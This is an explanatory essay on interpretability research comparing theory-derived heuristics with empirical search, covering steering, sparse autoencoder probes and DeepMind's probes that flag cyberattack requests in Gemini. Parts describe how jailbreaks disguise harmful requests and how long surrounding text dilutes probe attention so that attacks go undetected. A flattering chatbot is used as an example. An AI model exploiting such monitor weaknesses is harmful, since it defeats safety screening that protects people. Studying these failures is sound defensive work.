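# How often theory-derived heuristics beat empirical search in interpretability

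## What counts as theory, what counts as search, and how to score a contest between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. Engineers design the training process, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. They don't specify what the network learns, and nobody has to know how the finished network makes its predictions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as closer control or better design.

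We can test that definition because an engineer with a practical goal can also try many options and keep whichever scores best, which requires no knowledge of mechanisms. If researchers understand a network in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, their knowledge should at least sometimes lead to a better choice than trial and error does, or to an equally good one with less work.

### Inside a transformer

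Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from a noun earlier in the sentence. The MLP block works on each token separately, transforming the information already in its vector, and much factual recall seems to happen there.

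Both kinds of component add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is the same vector midway through the layer, once attention has made its addition, and the formula leaves out some rescaling. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token an activation. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put into it. She can also add something of her own.

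Many of the field's tools rest on two hypotheses about what activations contain. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along it should change the model's behaviour to match. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues list evidence on both sides. Simple linear tools work across many models and concepts, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures, and neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough dimensions. A rule derived from either hypothesis can therefore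 fail because the hypothesis is false in that case.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a statement is true. A high score shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical methods, repeats this caution.

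Difference-in-means is a cheap way to get a direction. A researcher averages the activations on examples that show some behaviour, averages them again on contrasting examples, and subtracts: $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. If she then adds the result to the residual stream while the model runs, it serves as a steering vector,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

with the number $\alpha$ setting the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

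A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields directions without any labelled examples. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, commonly 16 to 128 times as many items as the activation has numbers. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten activation, $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary item is active, and the second term penalises having many items active at once. Each item is a latent. Researchers look at the text that activates a latent most strongly and label it with the concept it seems to represent.

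Pruning means removing weights, heads, layers or stored tokens from a model while trying to preserve its performance, usually to reduce the compute or memory it needs. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. They often test such a claim with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. In a well-known case described by Zhang and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters scramble the input at the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives that answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring a single activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information about the fact.

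### Theory, search and the mixture of the two

A theory-derived heuristic is a rule for choosing a method, a place in the network or a setting. The rule follows from a hypothesis about how the network works, and the researcher fixes it before scoring the options on the task. An empirical search, or sweep, tries many options and keeps the one that scores best on validation data, which are examples set aside for making such choices. The search may use a simple grid, an optimiser, an evolutionary program or an AI agent.

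Few methods in real use are purely theory or purely search. Steering, for example, is usually a hybrid that takes its direction from theory and its layer and strength from a sweep. The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a direction exists and that subtracting two averages will roughly find it. It doesn't specify which layer to add the vector at or how strongly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good strength often takes empirical tuning. Theory narrows the options for the search, which would otherwise have to cover every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

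In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) go a step further towards theory. They also choose the layer by a geometric rule, based on how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering direction, and find only the strength by trial. The sweep they compare this with covers only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found that the other layers steer poorly. This restriction saves runs, but it counts as search because it records the results of old sweeps and contains no hypothesis about mechanism.

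Training a probe fits its weights to data, which is loosely a search, but both sides of a contest do it. A probe therefore counts as theory or search according to how someone chose its layer, tokens and type of classifier. When an optimiser selects which of a model's connections belong to a circuit, as in some of the methods that Barez and colleagues review, the method counts as search. A very thin theory, such as the premise that components with large activations matter most, still counts as theory, because it is a guess about how networks work and yields a rule in advance. Zhang and colleagues call ranking by activation size a lightweight heuristic, since a later layer may cancel a large activation. A win for such a rule is weaker evidence of understanding than a win for one that depends on a worked-out mechanism.

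### Four outcomes and a fraction

Interpretability papers have often failed to compare their methods with search. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers frequently propose methods without testing them against obvious alternatives, including random activations. Outperforming an unmodified model is a weak test, because a method can pass it and still do much worse than what an afternoon of trial and error would find.

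A comparison between theory and search can have four results. Theory wins if the heuristic's option outscores the one chosen by search, and search wins in the reverse case. The result is a tie if the difference is no larger than chance would produce on a test of that size. It is a hybrid if the best method, or one that matches it with less work, uses theory to make a shortlist and search to choose from it.

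These labels hide how close a loser came. The recovered share supplies that:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best} - \text{baseline}}.$$

"Baseline" is the score with no intervention, "selected" is the score of the heuristic's choice, and "best" is the score of the option the full sweep picked. Hundia and colleagues use this ratio. A share of 1 means the heuristic gained as much as the sweep, 0 means it gained nothing, and a negative value means it did harm. On fresh data the share can exceed 1, which means theory beat search.

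Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users. The model has 40 layers and the team considers five steering strengths, so a full sweep takes 200 runs. A hypothesis about where the model represents the user's opinion points to one layer in particular, and more loosely to a group of four. The team uses validation questions to choose the strength and, where there is a choice, the layer. It then scores each chosen setting on 200 new questions.

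| How the team chose the layer | Runs | Answers without flattery | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| The one layer the hypothesis names | 5 | 65% | (65 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.70 |
| Best of the four shortlisted layers | 20 | 78% | (78 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.96 |
| Best of all 40 layers | 200 | 80% | 1 |

Search beats the bare heuristic by 15 points, or 30 questions out of 200, which is too many to attribute to luck. The shortlist trails the full sweep by four questions, which could easily be luck, and it needs only a tenth of the runs, so the contest counts as a hybrid result. The bare heuristic may still be the sensible choice for someone who has hundreds of behaviours to steer and can accept 70% of the gain. The score therefore has to report the number of runs alongside the share of the gain.

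The fraction is unreliable when the sweep gains almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Barez and colleagues warn of this for a ratio of the same form in circuit research. In Hundia and colleagues' results on one model's tendency to agree with users, accuracy was 0.86 without steering, 0.88 with the sweep's choice and 0.82 with the heuristic's top layer, giving a recovered share of −2. The test had 50 questions, so the denominator of 0.02 represents a single question. Taking medians over many cases reduces the problem, as does excluding cases in which there was nothing to recover.

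### What makes a contest fair

The heuristic has to be stated before the search results are known. A researcher who sees that layer 17 works best can nearly always think of a reason why it should have. Presenting that reason as a prediction is called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains that this leads to overconfidence, because exploratory findings are more likely to be false positives than findings that survived a planned test. The standard remedy is preregistration, a public and dated statement of hypotheses and methods made before anyone looks at the data. NLP researchers had barely discussed it when *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) appeared. For machine learning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that a hypothesis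 should also state the range of settings the researcher plans to search.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers can then easily adjust prompts, models and settings until the result looks good. Some researchers doubt that preregistration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, but the paper's argument seems right, and it applies just as much to sweeps over a network's layers. Without preregistration, a reader can still check whether the rule was published before the contest and whether it can be computed without the scores it is supposed to predict. The rule that Hundia and colleagues use meets both conditions, because earlier work introduced the measure for a different purpose and computing it requires only the training examples.

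Comparable budgets are harder to define, since a heuristic is meant to use less compute. *PyHopper* (2022), which describes a tuning tool, warns that a researcher who tunes one method thoroughly and another carelessly hides a bias in the comparison. A contest between theory and search should therefore treat both sides equally in everything except the disputed choice. Hundia and colleagues tried the same five strengths at every layer, however they had chosen it, so that only the choice of layer differed. This took 5 runs for the top-ranked layer, 15 for the top three, and 110 for the sweep. The two sides may use different numbers of runs for the disputed choice, as long as the report gives both numbers. Ideally, it also shows how well the sweep does when it stops early. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that readers can't tell from the best score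 alone what a smaller search would have found. A heuristic that needs fewer runs than a 110-run sweep may still do no better than ten random runs.

Counting runs also favours theory in one respect, because it omits the months of work that produced the hypothesis. That omission matters less if the hypothesis is reused, since a good one may carry over to new models and behaviours, while a sweep has to start again for each.

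The last condition is that the final score comes from data that neither side used. Let $V(c)$ be the validation score of option $c$, let $s$ be the option with the highest validation score, and let $t$ be the heuristic's choice. If the sweep covered $t$ along with everything else, then

$$V(s) \geq V(t)$$

whatever the network is like, simply because $s$ is the maximum. A full sweep cannot lose on the data it searched, so a victory there carries no information. No such inequality holds for the scores on fresh data. A validation score is part merit and part luck, and picking the maximum selects for both. Imagine 22 layers that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and a validation set of 50 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of nearly 6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 22 would come out at around 90% on average, and on new questions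 it would fall back to 80%. Let the layers differ a little in merit, and a lucky mediocre layer can push out a better one that the heuristic would have named.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in ordinary machine learning by reanalysing tuning runs from seven published studies. Among runs where tuning could noticeably improve the test score, about 60% ended with a configuration that did at least as well on test data as every earlier leader. About 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried, which is a negative recovered share. The rates varied considerably between studies, and the risk is greatest with small datasets. This is a reason for caution in interpretability, where Hundia and colleagues used a validation set of 50 examples or fewer and could cite precedents for it.

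Tuning on the test data may do less damage than textbooks suggest. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* and found that such tuning did inflate scores. But in 20 of 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is reassuring only when every competitor tunes on the same data. A heuristic fixed in advance has nothing to tune, so in a contest between theory and search, only search's score is inflated.

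## Sparse autoencoder features against ordinary classifiers in probing

Probing is a good first case because the researchers who ran the main experiments began with a theory, drew a prediction from it and hoped to see it succeed. The theory is the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

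where $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction for one concept, and $a_j$ measures how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts $m$ can be far larger than $n$ because almost all the $a_j$ are zero for any given text. A sentence about basketball is rarely also about tax law and meningitis.

An ordinary probe works from $\mathbf{x}$, in which all these directions overlap. It has to fit thousands of weights, and with few labelled examples it may fit a chance pattern in the dataset instead of the concept. If an SAE has recovered the $\mathbf{f}_j$, each of its latents represents a concept, and if the concept of interest is among them, a probe has to learn only a handful of weights. Such a probe should need less data, cope better with wrong labels, and keep working when the text changes in ways unrelated to the concept.

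### The SAE probe and its opponents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They expected some tasks to be hard for any probe, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran most experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs were already available for both models.

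To build an SAE probe, they ran the model on each training text and took the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed everything before it. The SAE converted this activation into a list of latents $z$, between about 16,000 and a million entries long. For each latent $i$ they then computed the gap between its average on the positive training examples, $\mu_i^+$, and its average on the negative ones, $\mu_i^-$:

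$$d_i = |\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-|.$$

They kept the $k$ latents with the largest $d_i$ and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. They set $k$ to 16 for probes a person could read through and to 128 for better scores.

The SAE probes faced five ordinary classifiers, all working on raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which keeps weights small;
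- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation (PCA);
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each classifier's hyperparameters were chosen from 10 settings using validation data. None of the five classifiers relies on superposition, so this side of the comparison is a search over standard tools. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a positive example higher than a negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

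The team probed layer 20 because the ordinary classifiers did best there, which gave those classifiers a slight advantage. But the team also narrowed down the SAEs by comparing their average scores on test data, which slightly favored the SAEs because the ordinary classifiers could not benefit from this step.

### The quiver of arrows

With dozens of SAEs to choose from, some SAE probe will score best on many test sets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the quiver of arrows, where the quiver is the set of methods available to a practitioner. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this first with only the five ordinary classifiers, then with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures how much the SAE probes add to the ordinary classifiers.

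This is a lenient test of the theory because SAE probes only have to be better on some tasks, not on average, as long as validation data can identify those tasks. A hybrid of theory and search would therefore count as a success.

Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The practitioner's choice did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the whole fall comes from the 14 where she switched to an SAE probe. The team thought this unsurprising, since theory adds little when a probe has plenty of clean data.

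They therefore tested harder conditions in which SAEs should have an advantage. They tried 20 training-set sizes, from 1,024 examples down to 2, and 19 class balances, from 5% positive examples to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although they scored best on validation data for up to 40 datasets. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels to simulate label noise. The quiver doesn't work there because the validation labels are corrupt too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average across the datasets.

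The last hard condition was covariate shift, where the question stays the same but the test texts look different from the training texts. Across eight tasks, the team changed the language of some texts, altered the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used two existing datasets that are extreme versions of standard grammar and logic tests. The theory's prediction is clearest here, but SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

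In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE had a latent for exactly that phrase, with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. It was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept of a living room, which is what a person would have assumed from its label. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank latents by relevance, so that they could drop the ones that looked like accidents of the training data. This raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the main problem was that relevant latents failed to generalise.

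### Earlier wins and weaker opponents

Some earlier studies had favoured SAE probes. Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage on one dataset, using a probe that takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They also took the highest value of each number in the raw activation for the ordinary classifier, which works poorly because a single number there seldom means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets. Last-token SAE probes beat the ordinary ones 2.2% of the time, and taking the highest values across the prompt raised this to 19.6%. When the team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

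Another positive result, from Gallifant and colleagues, also relied on a last-token comparison. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They accept that the choice of baseline matters but warn against attributing the whole disagreement to it, since the studies also differ in model, data and choice of latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar for uses that depend on interpreting the latents. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that fires mostly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to a flaw in the data. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often. The flaw could also be found without an SAE, since the ordinary logistic regression responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over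 2.8 million tokens of general text.

Results were closer on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE latent repeatedly flagged sentences as ungrammatical that the dataset labelled grammatical, usually correctly. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression had flagged many of the same sentences, so the SAE wasn't necessary for finding the problem. But the single latent classified the mislabelled examples considerably better than logistic regression, presumably because the SAE wasn't trained on the faulty labels. The theory predicted this kind of advantage, though this is evidence from only one dataset.

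In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team said that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also said they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they put too little effort into making SAEs work.

### Google DeepMind and the disguised requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own test at about the same time and published it in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful, including users who disguise the request with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's refusals. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to put a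 dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

The team expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to do better on the new sources and jailbreaks. The second prediction was wrong. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data, and the best single latent did worse. Probes that used five or more latents were close to perfect on familiar data but transferred less well than the ordinary probe. The team suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat, and training them further on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. SAEs also lose some information when they reconstruct an activation, so a probe trained on the reconstructions did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations.

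The team acknowledges that the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. Early on, they found that one of the best latents for spotting harmful requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it from the data, so the ordinary probe could not learn them. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but accept that a simpler method might have worked.

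Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritize fundamental SAE research for now. They called the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other teams had found that SAEs performed poorly at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and clear wins over strong baselines were rare given how much work the field had done. The DeepMind test isn't fully independent of the 113-task study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both and the two studies used the same family of SAEs. It does add a realistic safety task, and its result was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

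### Where the prediction went wrong

The prediction assumes that models store concepts in superposition, that SAEs recover the stored directions, and that a probe generalises better when it uses only a few of those directions. A failed prediction doesn't show which of these assumptions is false.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind team came to share some of this doubt and wrote that they no longer knew whether probes built on an ideal SAE should outperform ordinary ones. One of them replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. He would have been content if SAE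 probes had come close, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations in which superposition holds by construction, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. It scored each SAE latent as a detector of the concept it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, and logistic regression reached 0.974. Some gap was likely, because logistic regression learned from labels and the latents didn't. But since SAEs can lose even when superposition holds exactly, their losses on real models are only weak evidence against it.

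Korznikov and colleagues found a more basic failure in a similar setting, with 3,200 artificial concepts in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the concepts. Yet all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which people usually take as a sign of success. The researchers also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 in probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of directions, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the selection step picks them out. Much of an SAE probe's score may therefore come from searching many directions, whether or not they match the model's own concepts.

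In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) defend the theory and attribute the poor results to the dictionaries. They point out that a model can store concepts as directions even if a linear probe can't recover them all. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they calculate that a linear method would need about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a suitable nonlinear method would need about 920. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. The calculation is about recovering every concept at once, so it doesn't show that an ordinary probe, which needs to recover only one, would fail.

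In artificial experiments, a classical algorithm that solves a fresh optimisation problem for each activation recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions. It failed when given the directions an SAE had learned, which pointed the wrong way. On real activations from Pythia-70M, the same algorithm with a better dictionary beat probes on raw activations. This is the closest the 2026 literature comes to reversing the verdict, but the model is more than a hundred times smaller than Gemma-2-9B. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the reported advantage is over ordinary SAEs.

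Better SAEs have so far done little to close the gap with ordinary classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that could have been chance. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues introduce a design without the usual one-step encoder. Using the single best latent for each of the 113 tasks, it averaged 0.789 accuracy, against 0.774 for the best conventional design trained on the same amount of data. They compared it only with other SAEs, so we don't know whether it would beat logistic regression. Another new design, in *Shaped SAEs* (2026), clearly beat older SAEs on a popular benchmark but only marginally on the 113 tasks. For images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports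 an F1 of 0.998 for an ordinary linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of latents, although the classifier had more supervision.

Compute requirements also favour ordinary classifiers. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics card to train one SAE for one layer of a small model, and Google trained its released SAEs for that model on billions of tokens. Logistic regression on a thousand labelled examples takes almost no compute. An SAE can be reused for any number of later probes, which spreads the training compute across them, but there is little reason to train one for probing if those probes score no better.

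### Finding concepts that nobody named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that probing is the wrong task for judging SAEs. In probing, the researcher names a concept and supplies labelled examples of it. A classifier can learn the concept directly from those labels, while an SAE probe works from an encoding of the activation that has lost information. Often, though, a researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. She may want to know what makes readers click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE can give her a long list of candidate concepts to check, which an ordinary probe can't do because it needs a concept to start with.

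Their main quantitative evidence comes from an earlier study led by Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors. The study trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more clicks. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts, direct prompting of a language model, or the same pipeline without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

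In a second example, Anthropic researchers gave a model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They used a close relative of an SAE and found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

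Errors also do less harm in this kind of work. If a latent misses half the headlines that contain a concept, a probe built on it will be poor. But a researcher who only uses the latent to find a hypothesis can label the headlines and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

The argument is plausible, and Smith and colleagues' own experience with question marks fits it. But Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results, to explain why some were positive and others negative, so those results can't also test it. The headline study did compare SAEs with other methods of discovery, but the rhyming example did not. Researchers who have looked for a competing method have sometimes found one. In Kantamneni and colleagues' work, logistic regression exposed the same dataset flaws as the SAE, although it yields one broad direction where an SAE can separate several independent clues.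 Marks reports that plain semantic search of the training data was a good baseline in an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden goal.

Marks expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from discovering unanticipated problems. He puts more weight on cases where people know which clue a model should ignore but have no labelled data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues used an SAE to find the latents related to gender and removed them, without using gender labels. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and he is less confident that the method will succeed on harder ones.

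## Probe designs reasoned out by hand against designs found by automated search

A probe also needs a rule for turning the activations of many tokens into one score. For short texts, the last token's activation is often enough, and most of the SAE comparisons used it. The right rule is less clear when a harmful request may be anywhere in a million tokens of code. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They reasoned out new designs by hand and also ran an automated search over designs, so both approaches were applied to the same task.

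The probes had to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes suit this task because Gemini computes the activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every request could double the cost. The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, because the activations of very long texts don't fit in an accelerator's memory. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so the probes had to work on inputs far longer than any they had trained on. To test this, the team surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

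### How long texts dilute an attention probe

The team started from the attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. A small neural network first shortens each token's activation to a vector $y_j$. The probe has several heads, each with two learned vectors: $q_h$ sets how much weight a token gets, and $v_h$ measures how harmful it looks. For $H$ heads and $n$ tokens, the score is

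$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{hj}\,(v_h^\top y_j), \qquad a_{hj} = \frac{\exp(q_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(q_h^\top y_k)}.$$

The $a_{hj}$ are softmax weights. They are all positive and add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight from the others.

Suppose a probe has one head and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. One telling token has $q^\top y = 5$ and $v^\top y = 10$, and every other token has 0 and −2. In a text of 100 tokens, the telling token gets $e^5/(e^5 + 99)$, or 60% of the weight, and the text scores 5.2. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same token gets 1.5% of the weight and the text scores −1.8, so the probe misses the attack.

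Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention must spread more thinly as a text gets longer if the values of $q^\top y$ stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest values differ by $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the weight. They measured an average $\delta$ of 5.7 in the attention heads of a small Google model reading about 4,000 tokens of code. With that spread, one token among 900,000 could get at most 0.03% of the weight. To get half, its value would have to exceed the others by about 13.7, and training a probe on short texts does little to produce such a large gap.

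The results fit this diagnosis. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones, and it raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. (The paper at one point calls this overtriggering, but by these figures the probe triggered too rarely.) *LongGuard* (2026) finds a similar failure in guardrails, which are language models that screen text for safety. In six of them, attention to an unsafe passage shrank as the harmless text around it grew. When the researchers removed this dilution by repeating the unsafe passage, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone wasn't the cause.

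This theory is mostly about the probe's arithmetic. Its only assumption about Gemini is that the signs of a harmful request remain detectable in a few tokens' activations, however much text surrounds those tokens. A probe based on the theory can therefore work even if nobody understands how Gemini processes the request.

### From the diagnosis to a working probe

The obvious remedy is to stop averaging. The team's MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head and ignores the rest:

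$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h^\top y_j).$$

In the example above, the text scores 10 at any length. On the real test, MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.76% of long harmless prompts.

When a probe uses the maximum score across tokens, a single misleading token can trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 looks harmful, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, and a text of 900,000 tokens almost certainly does. The team also set each probe's alarm threshold on short texts, which rarely contain such a token.

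False alarms are costly in a product where nearly all requests are innocent, and the team's measure of test error reflects this. The reported totals correspond closely to

$$\text{test error} = \frac{50F + 2L + 5M}{57},$$

where $F$ is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, $L$ is the rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks, and $M$ is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. By this measure, MultiMax did worse than the attention probe it was meant to repair, with 5.35% against 3.53%. Its false alarms on long prompts account for about 3.4 of those 5.35 points. The attention probe's missed long attacks added only about 1.5 points to its total.

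The next design keeps the softmax weights but applies them within a sliding window of $w$ tokens, then takes the highest window average. For one head, with $\alpha_j$ as the attention weight and $v_j$ as the harm score of token $j$,

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

With the team's setting of $w = 10$, the informative token in the example shares weight with only nine others, so its window scores 9.3 however long the text is. A stray token with the same harm score of 10 but no more weight than its neighbours would trigger MultiMax. It wouldn't trigger the rolling probe, because its window averages (10 − 18)/10 = −0.8. A lone token can trigger the rolling probe only if it scores high on both learned vectors. The rolling probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless prompts and had a test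 error of 2.64%.

The diagnosis suggested building probes around a maximum, but the team needed testing to find which of these designs worked well. It tested seven, with test errors from 2.50% to 38.14%. The worst was a MultiMax probe with 20 heads instead of 10, which raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. An earlier design from Anthropic researchers, which takes the maximum of a moving average and was also meant for long texts, had an error of 8.63%.

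### What AlphaEvolve found

For the automated search, the team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system for improving programs. According to Google Cloud, the user provides a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models then write altered versions, and those that score better become the parents of the next generation. The approach suits any problem with a number to optimise. In *Pando* (2026), a research agent used a comparable loop to improve an interpretability agent over 78 variants.

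Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the plain attention probe as its starting program, and it generated and scored about 2,500 designs. The team took one design from early in the run and one from the end, then retrained both on the final training data.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
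| Rolling window (selected by the team) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling window in training, MultiMax in testing | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 7.79% | 1.11% | 2.87% |
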